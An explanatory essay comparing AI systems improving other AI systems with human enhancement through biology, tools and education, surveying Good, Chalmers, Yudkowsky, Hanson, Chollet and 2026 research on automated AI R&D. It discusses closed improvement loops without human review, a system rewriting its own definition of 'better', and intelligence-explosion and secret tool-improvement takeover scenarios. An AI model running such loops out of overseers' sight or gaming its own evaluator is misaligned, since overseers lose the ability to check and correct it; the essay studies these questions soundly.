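# Can machines directly improve the intelligence of other machines, and how does that compare with improving human intelligence through biology or education?

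## What it means to improve an intelligence directly

An AI system is software, so in principle another program can change it, copy it and test the result. A brain is a living organ, and people improve its abilities mostly from outside, by teaching, feeding and treating the person. In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine cleverer than its designers could design one cleverer still. AI systems have now begun working on other AI systems, so evidence can help answer whether machines can improve other machines and how that compares with what education and biology do for people.

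Forecasters ask this question because the answer affects how fast AI could advance. While a few thousand people at the leading companies do the research, AI advances about as fast as they can think of and test ideas. If AI systems do the research, each better system also does the research better. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concentrate on software because a company can put an improved model to work on the next one almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that one leading developer's present hardware could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once an expert-level model costs no more to run than today's models do. They also cite Anthropic's figures for the share of its own research and development that AI completed with only high-level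 human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

Experts disagree about where this leads. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where the participants with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards very high automation, and the other expected slower progress and an early plateau. The camps made different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data might not settle their disagreement. According to the November 2026 *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and on some projects they test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

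Discussions of the subject often conflate three claims: that machines can improve machines, that they do it better than people, and that each improvement helps produce the next. A program that cuts the cost of training a model by one percent is a machine improving a machine, even if a competent engineer would have found the same saving in an afternoon and the cheaper model is no better at finding the next one.

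### How developers make a model

The leading systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight, and together the weights determine what the network does with an input. A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and how they connect. Most current models use the transformer architecture, which has a mechanism called attention for picking out the parts of the input that matter most.

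Having chosen an architecture, developers gather and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. Then they begin pre-training. The network predicts a piece of the data, such as the next word. A formula, the loss, measures how wrong the prediction was, and a learning rule nudges every weight in the direction that makes the error smaller. In its simplest form the rule is

θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old)),

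where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. Developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the field by an international group of experts. In post-training they train the model further on selected examples, or reward it for good answers; in mathematics and programming a checking program can hand out the reward. Finally they wrap the model in a harness, the code that manages its prompts, tools, memory and search and that lets it carry a task through many steps. A leading system made from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

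Nobody writes the weights. People design a process, and the process produces them.

Another machine could alter any item in that account: the data, the architecture, the learning rule, the weights or the harness. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, add the environment, meaning the tasks and conditions under which a system practises. They call whatever does the altering the improver, and they write one round of improvement as

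X(k+1) = I(k)(X(k); Φ(k)).

An improver takes one version of some part of a system, uses feedback on how well that version works, and produces the next version. The improver can be a research team, a search program or an AI agent. If the improver changes itself and then does better in later rounds, the process is recursive self-improvement. Liu and colleagues warn that a long run of gains in a system's ability at its tasks does not show that the improver has become better at making improvements.

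### Three senses of "directly"

An AI system can find and replace a faulty part in itself or another AI system when that part is ordinary code, as it is in the harness, the training scripts and the routines that drive the chips. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes changes to the harness as the most concrete case of an agent rewriting itself, since the agent can open the files and read them. A program can overwrite a model's weights as easily as any other numbers, but there are billions of them, and there is no manual for which ones to change to make the model better at algebra.

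Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, suggests as a conditional hypothesis that people and machines are opaque at opposite levels. People can often describe their goals and strategies, and revise them by thinking, but they cannot observe their own synapses. An engineer can inspect and alter a model's low-level workings, although the model itself may neither represent nor control them. If this is roughly right, the popular picture of a program that reads and rewrites its own mind is a poor description of present systems.

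Improving something does not always require understanding how it works, though. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing genetics, by planting many variants and keeping the seed of the best. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google, similarly generates candidate programs and scores them with an automatic evaluator. Chen and colleagues list its discoveries, including faster routines for multiplying matrices (the arithmetic that fills most of a training run), better scheduling in Google's data centres and simpler circuits for its AI chips. Automated searches for new architectures also use trial and selection. This method needs many trials that each use few resources, and a score that reflects the real aim. It fails when raising the score no longer serves that aim.

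An AI system can also do the developer's job of training a successor. The most advanced published example in Chen and colleagues' survey ran the whole post-training of a model with 30 billion weights. Over four rounds and several weeks, without human intervention, the system proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. The model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry had 0.87, and placed eighth of roughly 4,000. The system also showed real research judgement. Partway through, it detected that its internal test scores were reaching new records while the external score stayed the same, and it began to count a record on the internal test against a candidate. Still, people had set the objective and the range of permitted changes. Inventing a training method is harder, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*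 (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that recent models reached at most 15% of the gain from a method that people had devised.

AI systems today edit code they can read, select among candidates when a program can score them, and train successors within limits people set. The forecasts depend mostly on training successors, because that is how large changes are made to the weights.

None of this requires a machine to modify itself, so "machines improving machines" is a safer phrase than "self-modification". Koch points out that whether a system has modified itself depends on where one draws its boundary. If an outside trainer alters a model, the model has not modified itself, but the model and trainer taken as one system perhaps have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly notes that recursive improvement can run through an arrangement of agents, people, automated evaluators and computers,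 with no single program rewriting its own code.

### What the research improves, and who checks it

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted them along two axes, one of which is what the system improves. On that axis, 393 papers concern the system's behaviour in use, including its outputs, memory and harness. Another 340 concern training on data or rewards that the system generates, 318 concern the evaluator (the test, checker or judge that decides what counts as better), and 139 concern the research process. The remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety.

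The other axis is how much people oversee the changes. A person may review every change, or may let an automatic signal pick the changes, then audit the outcome and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers study automatic selection under human audit, and closed loops are rare everywhere. According to the survey, the most consequential kind of closed loop is a system that rewrites its own definition of "better".

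These counts show only roughly where the activity is, because the sample came from keyword searches, a single annotator checked the sorting, 74% of the papers date from 2026, and companies publish only part of what they do. The survey's more durable finding is that self-improvement has gone furthest where a proof checker or test suite evaluates the result, and least far where a model evaluates its own work unaided. The reliability of a reported gain therefore depends on the evaluator used to measure it.

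### The human counterparts

Most parts of an AI system have a rough counterpart in a person, and the table lists them alongside the ways people can change each one.

| Part of an AI system | Nearest human counterpart | Means of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Brain anatomy | Genes, through a choice among embryos or, in principle, editing |
| Learning rule | The chemistry by which synapses change | Drugs, electrical or magnetic stimulation |
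| Weights | Strengths of synapses | Schooling and practice |
| Data | Experience, lessons, books | A better curriculum |
| Harness | Notebooks, calculators, computers | New tools and habits |
| Chips | Neurons and their energy supply | Implants, so far in a few patients |

Schooling is the closest human match to training a model. A teacher chooses the lessons and marks the answers, and the pupil's brain changes in response, without the teacher adjusting any synapses directly. Chen and colleagues also compare a student's notebook of past errors to the memory that some agents keep of failed attempts, and a teacher who marks each line of a derivation to a training method that rewards each step. Choosing an embryo by its genes looks more like growing a crop than repairing a machine, because the parent would know almost nothing about what most of the relevant variants do.

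People have the most freedom to change their tools. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that writing and printing let people preserve and share what they had learned, so that others did not have to work it out again. People can change almost nothing at the top of the table. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) says that a person cannot modify the architecture of her brain and has only the room inside her skull. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists further limits on the brain, including cell count, energy, signalling speed and memory, and observes that other possible minds need not share them. This establishes that machines have room for improvement, but not how hard the improvements are to find.

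### IQ points and benchmark scores

Human and machine gains come in different units, and no exchange rate connects them.

An IQ score compares a person with other people of the same age. Test makers give the test to a large sample, then set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. Someone at 107 has done better than about 68% of the sample, and someone at 115 better than about 84%. The scale has no true zero, so a person at 120 is not a fifth more intelligent than a person at 100. If everybody improved by the same amount, the test makers would re-centre the scale to make the average 100 again.

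A benchmark score is the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that a model solves, regardless of how others perform. A rise from 40% to 80% doubles the number of tasks solved, but how much improvement that represents depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. The score also stops at 100%, however much better later models become. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results often seem to overstate practical usefulness. It also calls current abilities "jagged" because a system may excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks.

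Because of that jaggedness, we can't assume that an IQ test predicts how well a model will do on other tasks. A short test predicts a good deal about a person's performance elsewhere because people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together.

For some purposes, engineers have a better unit of improvement, the amount of computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, report that this amount has fallen about threefold a year for image recognition over roughly a decade, and perhaps sixfold a year for modern models. A threefold reduction means the same thing from any starting point, unlike a ten-point gain on a benchmark. The human equivalent would be the hours of teaching a pupil needs to reach a set standard, but IQ points can't be converted into hours of teaching.

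### Five measures that fit both sides

Without a common scale, the comparison has to rely on simpler questions that apply to schools, drugs and training runs alike.

Gains in human intelligence are measured in IQ points or standard deviations, and gains in machine intelligence in tasks solved or computation saved. In both cases the gain should appear on held-out tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in choosing the change. Otherwise, a pupil who has practised the test or a model whose developers tuned it to the benchmark may score higher without being more intelligent.

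Methods of improving intelligence differ in how long a round takes, from the start of one change until the next can build on it. An agent can edit a harness and test it within minutes if the tests are short. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. A school education takes over a decade, and a change to inherited genes takes a generation to show its effect in adults.

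How much money, computation and human labour does the improvement require? The total should include failed attempts, which can make up most of it when the method is trial and selection.

Ways of improving intelligence differ in how easily others can copy the gain. A model's weights are a file, so every machine that loads the file has whatever the training achieved. Passing a skill to a different model takes further training, usually on the first model's outputs. What one person has learned has to be taught again to the next. Textbooks, methods and tools are easy to copy, however, so ease of copying varies as much among the ways of improving human intelligence as it does between people and machines.

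An improvement may not add to earlier ones. If two changes fix the same fault, the later one contributes nothing. Gains in AI have a fairly good record of adding up. Genewein and colleagues attribute the savings in computation largely to many small changes that stack, and less to a few breakthroughs. *From Grind to Grasp* reserves the term "recursive gain" for a stronger property, in which a system helps to build a successor that is itself better at improving. The successor can then make a similar advance with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Gains can add up without being recursive. For example, ten changes that each cut a training bill by a tenth leave about 35% of the bill, even if the tenth change took as much work to find as the first.

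## The case that machines can be redesigned and brains cannot

Good made the argument twice, first in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), which already compared machines with people. Good reasoned that engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could build one with that of a human baby at many times the cost, and one with that of a baby Newton for slightly more. They could then educate the machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

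He thought machine intelligence was unlikely to have a ceiling, but if it did, the main hope of explosive progress in science would lie with "specially bred men and women". Human brains might already be close to a size limit, because a smaller neuron might send too noisy a signal and a larger head might make its owner top-heavy. Programmers, by contrast, could already change a program in minutes.

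The better-known version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

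Good's argument depends mostly on his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. If a machine beats people at everything intellectual, it also beats them at engineering. It doesn't follow that its successor will be better by as wide a margin or arrive quickly. Good also expected the first such machine to be hard to build, and thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

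### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers rewrote the argument so that a critic would have to say which step fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

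1. Before long, AI will exist (the equivalence premise).
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after (the extension premise).
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after (the amplification premise).
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Every line includes the condition "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention. The timescales are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades.

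Good's reasoning supports the amplification premise, and Chalmers gives it a mathematical form. Let G(x) measure how much of some ability a system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest level of that ability that x can build into another system. Suppose that people, AI₀, can build a system AI₁ that exceeds them by a factor δ, so that G(AI₁) = δG(AI₀). Suppose also that any proportional rise in G brings at least as large a proportional rise in G′. Then AI₁ can build an AI₂ that exceeds AI₁ by at least the factor δ, and so on down the line:

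G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿG(AI₀).

A hundredfold gain takes log 100 / log δ generations. If each system is 10% better than the one before, that is 49 generations.

Chalmers calls the second supposition the proportionality thesis. He considers it the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising target for critics, since returns might diminish from one generation to the next. In its defence, he says that fairly small differences in people's design ability seem to make large differences to what they design. His example is that Alan Turing gave the world the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This suggests that ability matters a great deal to whether a design appears at all, but it is weak support for the thesis because it compares only two people, and the thesis is about a long chain of machines.

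Chalmers's version improves on Good's in two ways. First, it doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. G could be programming ability, provided that the other abilities people care about rise with it. Second, the chain can start from a system far below human level overall, if that system can build systems better than itself, whereas Good's has to start from one that beats people at everything. Present AI, with its uneven abilities, fits Chalmers's description more easily than Good's.

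Chalmers credits a separate argument, about speed, to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of research, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three. These intervals add up to four years, by which time the speed would be infinite. That is physically impossible, and the time needed to build chip factories would slow the doublings long before they reached physical limits. Still, faster researchers could bring the next improvement sooner even if they were no cleverer.

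### Extendible methods

The extension premise depends on how people make the first human-level AI. Chalmers says AI+ will follow if they use an "extendible method", one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.

People can already reliably produce human-level intelligence by having children. Chalmers doubts that this method is extendible, noting that better sex does not produce geniuses. Parents start a process they don't control, and doing their part more skilfully barely changes the result. He allows that genetic engineering might change this.

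Brains simulated on a computer have the same problem as biological ones. Making a simulation more accurate brings it closer to the original brain, but past a certain point it does not make it more intelligent. Further improvement would require running the simulation faster or altering it, and altering it is a different method with its own difficulties.

Machine learning seems to pass the test. Chalmers expected that if it produced a human-level system, developers could soon improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. The yearly reductions in computation support his general point. But people made most of those reductions, which leaves open whether machines will extend the method themselves.

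Chalmers allows that genetic changes, drugs, surgery, education or implants might produce people who then find further enhancements. But he suspects that this would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because a biological core would limit the speed of thought and perhaps its organisation.

### What software can do that a brain cannot

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives the fullest list of machine advantages. An upload is a hypothetical copy of a particular human mind that runs as a program. The paper groups uploads and AI systems together as "digital minds", which helps separate the benefits of being software from the benefits of good design.

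Some of the advantages come from hardware. A digital mind can move to a faster computer, and even a 10% gain in speed is worth more than an extra month of thinking each year. Adding processors helps less predictably. If a fraction f of a task can run in parallel, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from n processors as

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

If 90% of a task can run in parallel (f = 0.9), a thousand processors finish it only about ten times as fast as one. But they may let the system tackle a larger problem or pursue more lines of thought at once.

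A digital mind could also replace its own algorithms. In the simplest case, it would read a paper describing a better version of a procedure it uses and switch to that version. The possible gains are large. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. Human researchers found those algorithms, so the second figure shows only how much the algorithms for one kind of problem could be improved.

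More ambitiously, the mind could design new mental modules, each specialised for one kind of information. Human vision has such modules, which is why a blue cup still looks blue when the light changes. Sotala borrows AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would perceive the structure of a program as readily as people perceive the objects in a room, though the most valuable module would be one that designs other modules.

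Copying a digital mind is much less speculative. Sotala notes that raising an American child cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and that people typically need two or three decades before they do productive work. A second copy of a digital mind needs only the hardware to run on. Copying part of a mind would be better still, because if a skill came as a self-contained module, one mind could master it and pass it to all the others.

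A digital mind could experiment on copies of itself in ways that no school or hospital could experiment on people. It could make thousands or even millions of copies, give each a different modification, test them over a long period, and delete the ones whose changes did harm or did nothing.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought these ideas to a wide readership, has a similar list that includes "editability" and "duplicability". Bostrom also compares several routes to greater intelligence, including biological enhancement, links between brains and computers, and better-organised groups of people. He thinks biological enhancement is feasible, but that machines ultimately have far greater potential.

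### Why evolution left the brain hard to change

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) argues that brains are hard to improve because evolution builds on what is already there and can't go back to revise it. Once other genes depend on a gene, a mutation in it breaks everything that relies on it, so the gene is "set in concrete". His example is the genes that lay out an embryo's body plan. A mutation in one of them can produce an otherwise normal fruit fly embryo with no head. Many of these genes have stayed the same in flies and humans since their last common ancestor.

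Evolution can't easily introduce a complicated new mechanism all at once, either. Suppose a mechanism needs ten genes, and each is carried independently by half the population. Only one individual in 1,024 (2¹⁰) has all ten, so natural selection rarely has a chance to favor the mechanism. Complex machinery has to evolve one useful piece at a time, with each new piece building on those everyone already has.

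The body also limits brain size. *The Problem* (2025), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, observes that walking upright limited the width of the birth canal, which held back the evolution of larger brains. Giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips.

This explains why evolution didn't produce a better brain better than it explains why people couldn't modify one, since a surgeon or geneticist doesn't have to work in small inherited steps. The argument also applies to software more than its supporters tend to admit. Large programs fill up with old code that nobody dares touch because so much else depends on it, and the layers of a trained network adapt to one another, so changing one can stop the others working properly. The engineer's real advantage is being able to break a copy,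 see what happened and go back to the original.

### How long a round takes

Invented round numbers can illustrate the advantage of quick trials. Suppose researchers change something about how children develop, then wait about 20 years to judge the resulting adults. Ten successive rounds would take 200 years. If a training experiment takes one day and a developer runs 100 variants at a time, the developer can complete 1,000 trials in ten days.

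Those trials still amount to only ten successive rounds, and adding rounds improves the result more than adding copies. If the variants' effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the developer can measure them perfectly, the best of 100 variants will be about 2.5s better than the average one. Keeping the best variant in each of ten rounds would then gain about 25s, provided that gains add up and good ideas don't run out. Testing all 1,000 variants in a single round would gain only about 3.2s.

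The effect of a change is also easier to isolate in machines, because every variant can start from the same file. Children differ from the start, so a school trial may need hundreds of pupils to distinguish a small effect from those differences.

The illustration favors machines too much, because an experiment that takes a day involves a small model or a small adjustment, while training a leading model takes three months or more. Ten successive generations of leading models would take at least two and a half years. Developers save time by testing ideas on small models first, but an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one.

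The comparison also overstates how long it takes to test improvements in people. A test at the end of the school year can show whether a method of teaching children to read works. At one round a year, ten rounds take a decade, which is only four times as long as the ten frontier training runs. The much larger ratios apply to changes whose results show only in adults, such as changes to inherited genes.

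Chalmers's 49 generations of 10% improvements would take seven weeks if each generation took one day, about 12 years if each took three months, and 980 years if each took 20 years.

### Which steps require understanding

"Redesign" covers several different activities, which make different demands.

| Activity | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Running many copies of a capable system | A file to copy and enough chips |
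| Keeping the best of many variants | Quick trials and a score that reflects the real aim |
| Training a better successor | Quick trials, a sound score and a supply of promising changes |
| Moving one skill to another system as a module | Knowing which weights hold the skill and whether they will work elsewhere |
| Designing a new mental module | Knowing how the existing parts work together |
| Proving a change correct before making it | An exact description of the system and of its goals |

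The top three rows need only copying and fast experiments. The others assume that a person or machine understands the design. Sotala notes that new modules, the transfer of skills, freedom from human biases and several other advantages on the list depend, to differing degrees, on digital minds being easy to understand and modify, which they might not be. Intelligence might follow from a compact theory, as gravitation does, or it might be a collection of special tricks, in which case improving it could be slow. Even then, it would still be possible to try related designs systematically.

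Yudkowsky originally had in mind a machine that could understand itself. He argued that engineers can predict what a computer chip will do because they choose designs they understand, and that they can check a chip with 155 million transistors using a machine-verified proof. An AI might similarly prove its own modifications correct, and so keep its goals stable through a great many of them. He contrasted this with researchers who collect algorithms that happen to work, without deeply understanding how the whole system operates.

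AI developed in a way closer to the second, and MIRI now describes modern AIs as "grown" rather than designed. In this respect, a neural network is more like an upload than like the transparent machine Yudkowsky described.

That weakens the contrast between a tangled brain and a cleanly engineered machine, but not the whole case. Chalmers's extension premise is unaffected, because a method can be extendible even if nobody understands what it produces. The amplification premise is more doubtful, because the proportionality thesis requires each new system to be better than the last at making improvements, and trial and selection don't guarantee that.

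A machine with a readable design might still be unable to keep improving itself. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky discussed two programs that could modify themselves but soon stopped benefiting from it. One is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. When it is applied to its own code, it gains speed once, perhaps 50%, and then nothing more. The other is EURISKO, an early AI program that improved some of its own rules for discovering rules, used those to make a few further improvements, and then stopped making progress. Both programs had full access to their own workings, but Yudkowsky argued that they weren't intelligent enough to find more improvements.

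Yudkowsky nevertheless expected a sufficiently capable AI to go very far very fast, because it could use its intelligence to improve itself. Human brains have improved technology enormously, but people have not used that technology to redesign the brain. Yudkowsky compares this to an investor who spends the interest on a bond, so that total earnings grow linearly, y = mt. An AI that improves itself is like an investor who reinvests the interest. Its rate of progress is proportional to the level it has already reached, dy/dt = my, so it grows exponentially. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls the crucial quantity the "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

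From this he concludes that recursive self-improvement should either fizzle out or explode, with only a very narrow range of possibilities in between. The mathematics doesn't support such a sharp division. If the equation is instead dy/dt = m√y, each doubling of ability speeds up progress by only about 41%, and ability eventually grows in proportion to the square of time, without ever levelling off or exploding. For any exponent on y between zero and one, growth continues without limit while its percentage rate falls. Yudkowsky argues that the history of evolution and technology makes such a middle course unlikely for AI, but that is a claim about the returns, which we can't infer from how easily software can be copied and edited.

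## The case that people already improve their own intelligence, through culture and tools

Good, Chalmers and Yudkowsky all compared a machine with a human brain. Their critics object that a brain on its own solves very little. An engineer who designs a bridge relies on algebra, software, colleagues and what earlier engineers learned from bridges that collapsed. This combination of people, tools and knowledge has been getting better at solving problems for thousands of years, and many of its improvements have helped people make further ones. On this view, that history of self-improvement is the best guide to how fast AI could improve itself.

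### Engelbart's unit

Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, gave the most detailed early version of this argument in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He doubted that intelligence was what limited people's intellectual effectiveness, and thought that better tools and methods could improve that effectiveness as much as transport had improved since the days of horses and sailing boats.

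Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person together with their language, artifacts (physical tools) and methodology (ways of organising work). Someone with the same brain and senses but none of this background could not drive through traffic or request a book from a library. Even a number word helps, because a shepherd without one would have to remember what each of 27 sheep looked like to notice that one was missing.

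Engelbart also tied a pencil to a brick and found that writing with it was slower, less precise and tiring for the hand. He imagined people with brains as good as ours who had never had a better writing tool. Long calculations and carefully written arguments would have taken them so much effort that their commerce and government might have developed quite differently. The experiment shows how much a bad tool can hold people back, but not how much a tool better than the pencil would help.

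Engelbart described an imaginary writing machine that could copy passages from old drafts into new ones, much as a word processor does. The direct gain is faster typing, but a writer who can rearrange text easily can also follow more complicated trains of thought. The machine makes other changes worthwhile too, such as keeping files that would otherwise be too much trouble to maintain. Engelbart was willing to call the result "intelligence amplification", provided everyone understood that the person's native intelligence stayed the same and that the amplified intelligence belonged to the person and the tools together.

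Researchers call this process cumulative culture. Each generation learns what its predecessors worked out, changes some of it and passes on the result, until people are using techniques that nobody could have invented alone. In 2008 the psychologists Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen reproduced this on a small scale in the laboratory. They asked groups of people to make paper aeroplanes or build towers out of spaghetti and modelling clay, and kept replacing members so that newcomers could watch the people before them. Later members built planes that flew further and towers that stood taller, although they were no cleverer than earlier members. But one person could also improve a paper aeroplane by practising, so the experiment is better evidence of how cumulative culture works than of how much it can achieve.

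### Tools for making tools

Engelbart wanted to speed this process up deliberately. He recommended that his proposed research programme begin by helping computer programmers, for three reasons. Whether a program works is an unusually clear test. Programmers can also tackle large, realistic problems without involving many other people. The researchers were themselves programmers, so they could use each new tool to build the next one.

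Engelbart planned to let four to six people find their own ways to get better at whatever programming their research required. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, they would adopt more careful scientific methods. If there were gains, the programme would split into two groups, one making tools for the researchers and the other turning the results into systems for everyone else. Engelbart called this feedback "bootstrapping", and it has the structure of recursive self-improvement, with people as part of the loop.

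Engelbart tried this with a team that built a working hypertext system. In 1968 the team showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and other tools that became ordinary decades later. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools did not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson used this outcome as a test case in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky.

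Hanson doubted that a few missing insights were to blame. He thought even a trip through time to see modern software would have made little difference, because most tools need thousands of small insights to become effective. These insights usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

In Hanson's general account of such loops, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Sometimes tools aid each other in a circle, and if the circle is short and the aid is strong, they all improve quickly together. These bursts of improvement usually end, and Hanson counted at most three in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially. He asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that planned to improve its tools in secret until it could take over most industries, and to say what evidence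 would persuade them to invest. He thought the same standard should apply to a small team of AIs that expected to improve itself past everyone else.

Engelbart's failure is limited evidence because it is one case, and a team may lose its funding before it runs out of improvements to make. According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Engelbart Insufficiently Recursive*, Yudkowsky had a different explanation, which was that the mouse made people more productive but not much better at finding further productivity gains. Both explanations fit what happened. Hanson's predicts that an AI laboratory working alone will also stall, while Yudkowsky's predicts that the outcome will depend on what the laboratory's AI is good at.

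The debate also mixed two questions: how fast improvement goes and whether one competitor gets far ahead. On the second, Hanson listed conditions that keep competitors close, such as leaks of information, shared standards, and designs whose quality depends on many small choices instead of a few crucial ones. He believed farming and industry spread more evenly than the earliest form of life did, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added another factor, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next step. Hanson wasn't convinced that AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams.

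Hanson could be right about this and the growth could still be very fast. If twenty companies copy one another's discoveries, none of them dominates the world, but all their machines may improve quickly.

### Chollet's essay

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, made a broader attack in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

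Chollet argued that intelligence is always specialised for particular tasks and settings. A human brain is specialised for human life and might not survive long in an octopus's body. Children who grow up without human company do not develop human abilities. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats random chance on average across all possible problems.

The theorem is the weakest part of this. It gives equal weight to worlds with no patterns in them, and we don't live in one. MIRI's reply illustrates the point with a coin that may be biased. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, then after M heads and N tails the probability that the next toss is heads is

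(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, this rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads on the next toss. It starts with no information about the particular coin, but with enough tosses it can predict coins of any bias. If instead every possible sequence of tosses were equally likely, we could learn nothing about the next toss from a thousand heads in a row, and no method could beat guessing. So a method can be usefully general by doing well across the many kinds of regularity in the real world.

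Chollet is right that even a general learner needs some experience. Yudkowsky agreed, but denied that it must need a lot or learn slowly. His best example is the board game Go. Human players had built up their knowledge of the game over many generations, through books, teachers and records of old games. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero started with none of that, played against itself for three days and became far better than any person.

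This refutes the claim that no single system can outpace a whole culture. It doesn't show that one could do so in science, because a computer can play Go as often as its hardware allows and determine with certainty who won each game, while a chemist has to wait for the reaction. Yudkowsky asked what would make general reasoning different from Go, and one plausible difference is the difficulty of getting reliable results from the real world.

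Chollet also observed that people with exceptional IQs rarely solve major outstanding problems or take control of their surroundings, though they should if the brain were the deciding factor. Yudkowsky replied that Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so the differences among people are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do. He added that humans have built rockets, while even the cleverest chimpanzee has not. That comparison supports him less than he suggests, because humans differ from chimpanzees in culture as well as in brains.

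### Is science speeding up?

If culture is a self-improving system, its history should show how self-improvement proceeds. Chollet thought it was linear. In passages MIRI quotes, he judged that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and that mathematics moves no faster now than in 1920, even though far more people do research today. In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck, and that the growing number of published papers measures the resources science consumes rather than its progress.

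Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy, which has grown exponentially. He broadly agreed that science has recently progressed linearly, but blamed human bureaucracy for this.

Economic output and the pace of discovery are different measures. Output rises partly because there are more people and machines, so it can grow exponentially even while discoveries come at a steady pace. Chollet's comparison of half-centuries depends on deciding how many lesser discoveries equal quantum mechanics. If he is right, a growing number of researchers is making discoveries at a steady rate, so each researcher contributes less. Models of diminishing returns start from this observation.

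Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in AI research. In reply, Yudkowsky guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of 50 if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had the same computers. He guessed a factor of 5 at most if the researchers stayed the same but their processors were a thousand times faster.

These numbers are only guesses, but they put Yudkowsky closer to Chollet than the tone of their exchange suggests. If progress rises as a power of each input, a 50-fold gain in progress from a thousandfold speed-up of researchers implies an exponent of log 50 / log 1,000, or about 0.57. Doubling the researchers' speed would then raise the pace of progress by about 48%. The second guess implies an exponent of at most 0.23, so doubling the computing speed would add no more than about 18%. Yudkowsky, too, expected bottlenecks to remove most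 of the gain, but he thought the remaining gain would be very large.

### What counts as the self

Today's AI systems give the old argument a new form. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what "self" refers to in "self-improvement". Any improvement loop needs a signal that distinguishes better results from worse ones, and something has to revise that signal when it stops being useful. Training on automatically checkable answers has made models much better at code and mathematics, but Salvaggio doubts that the models are improving equally in the other abilities the loop would need.

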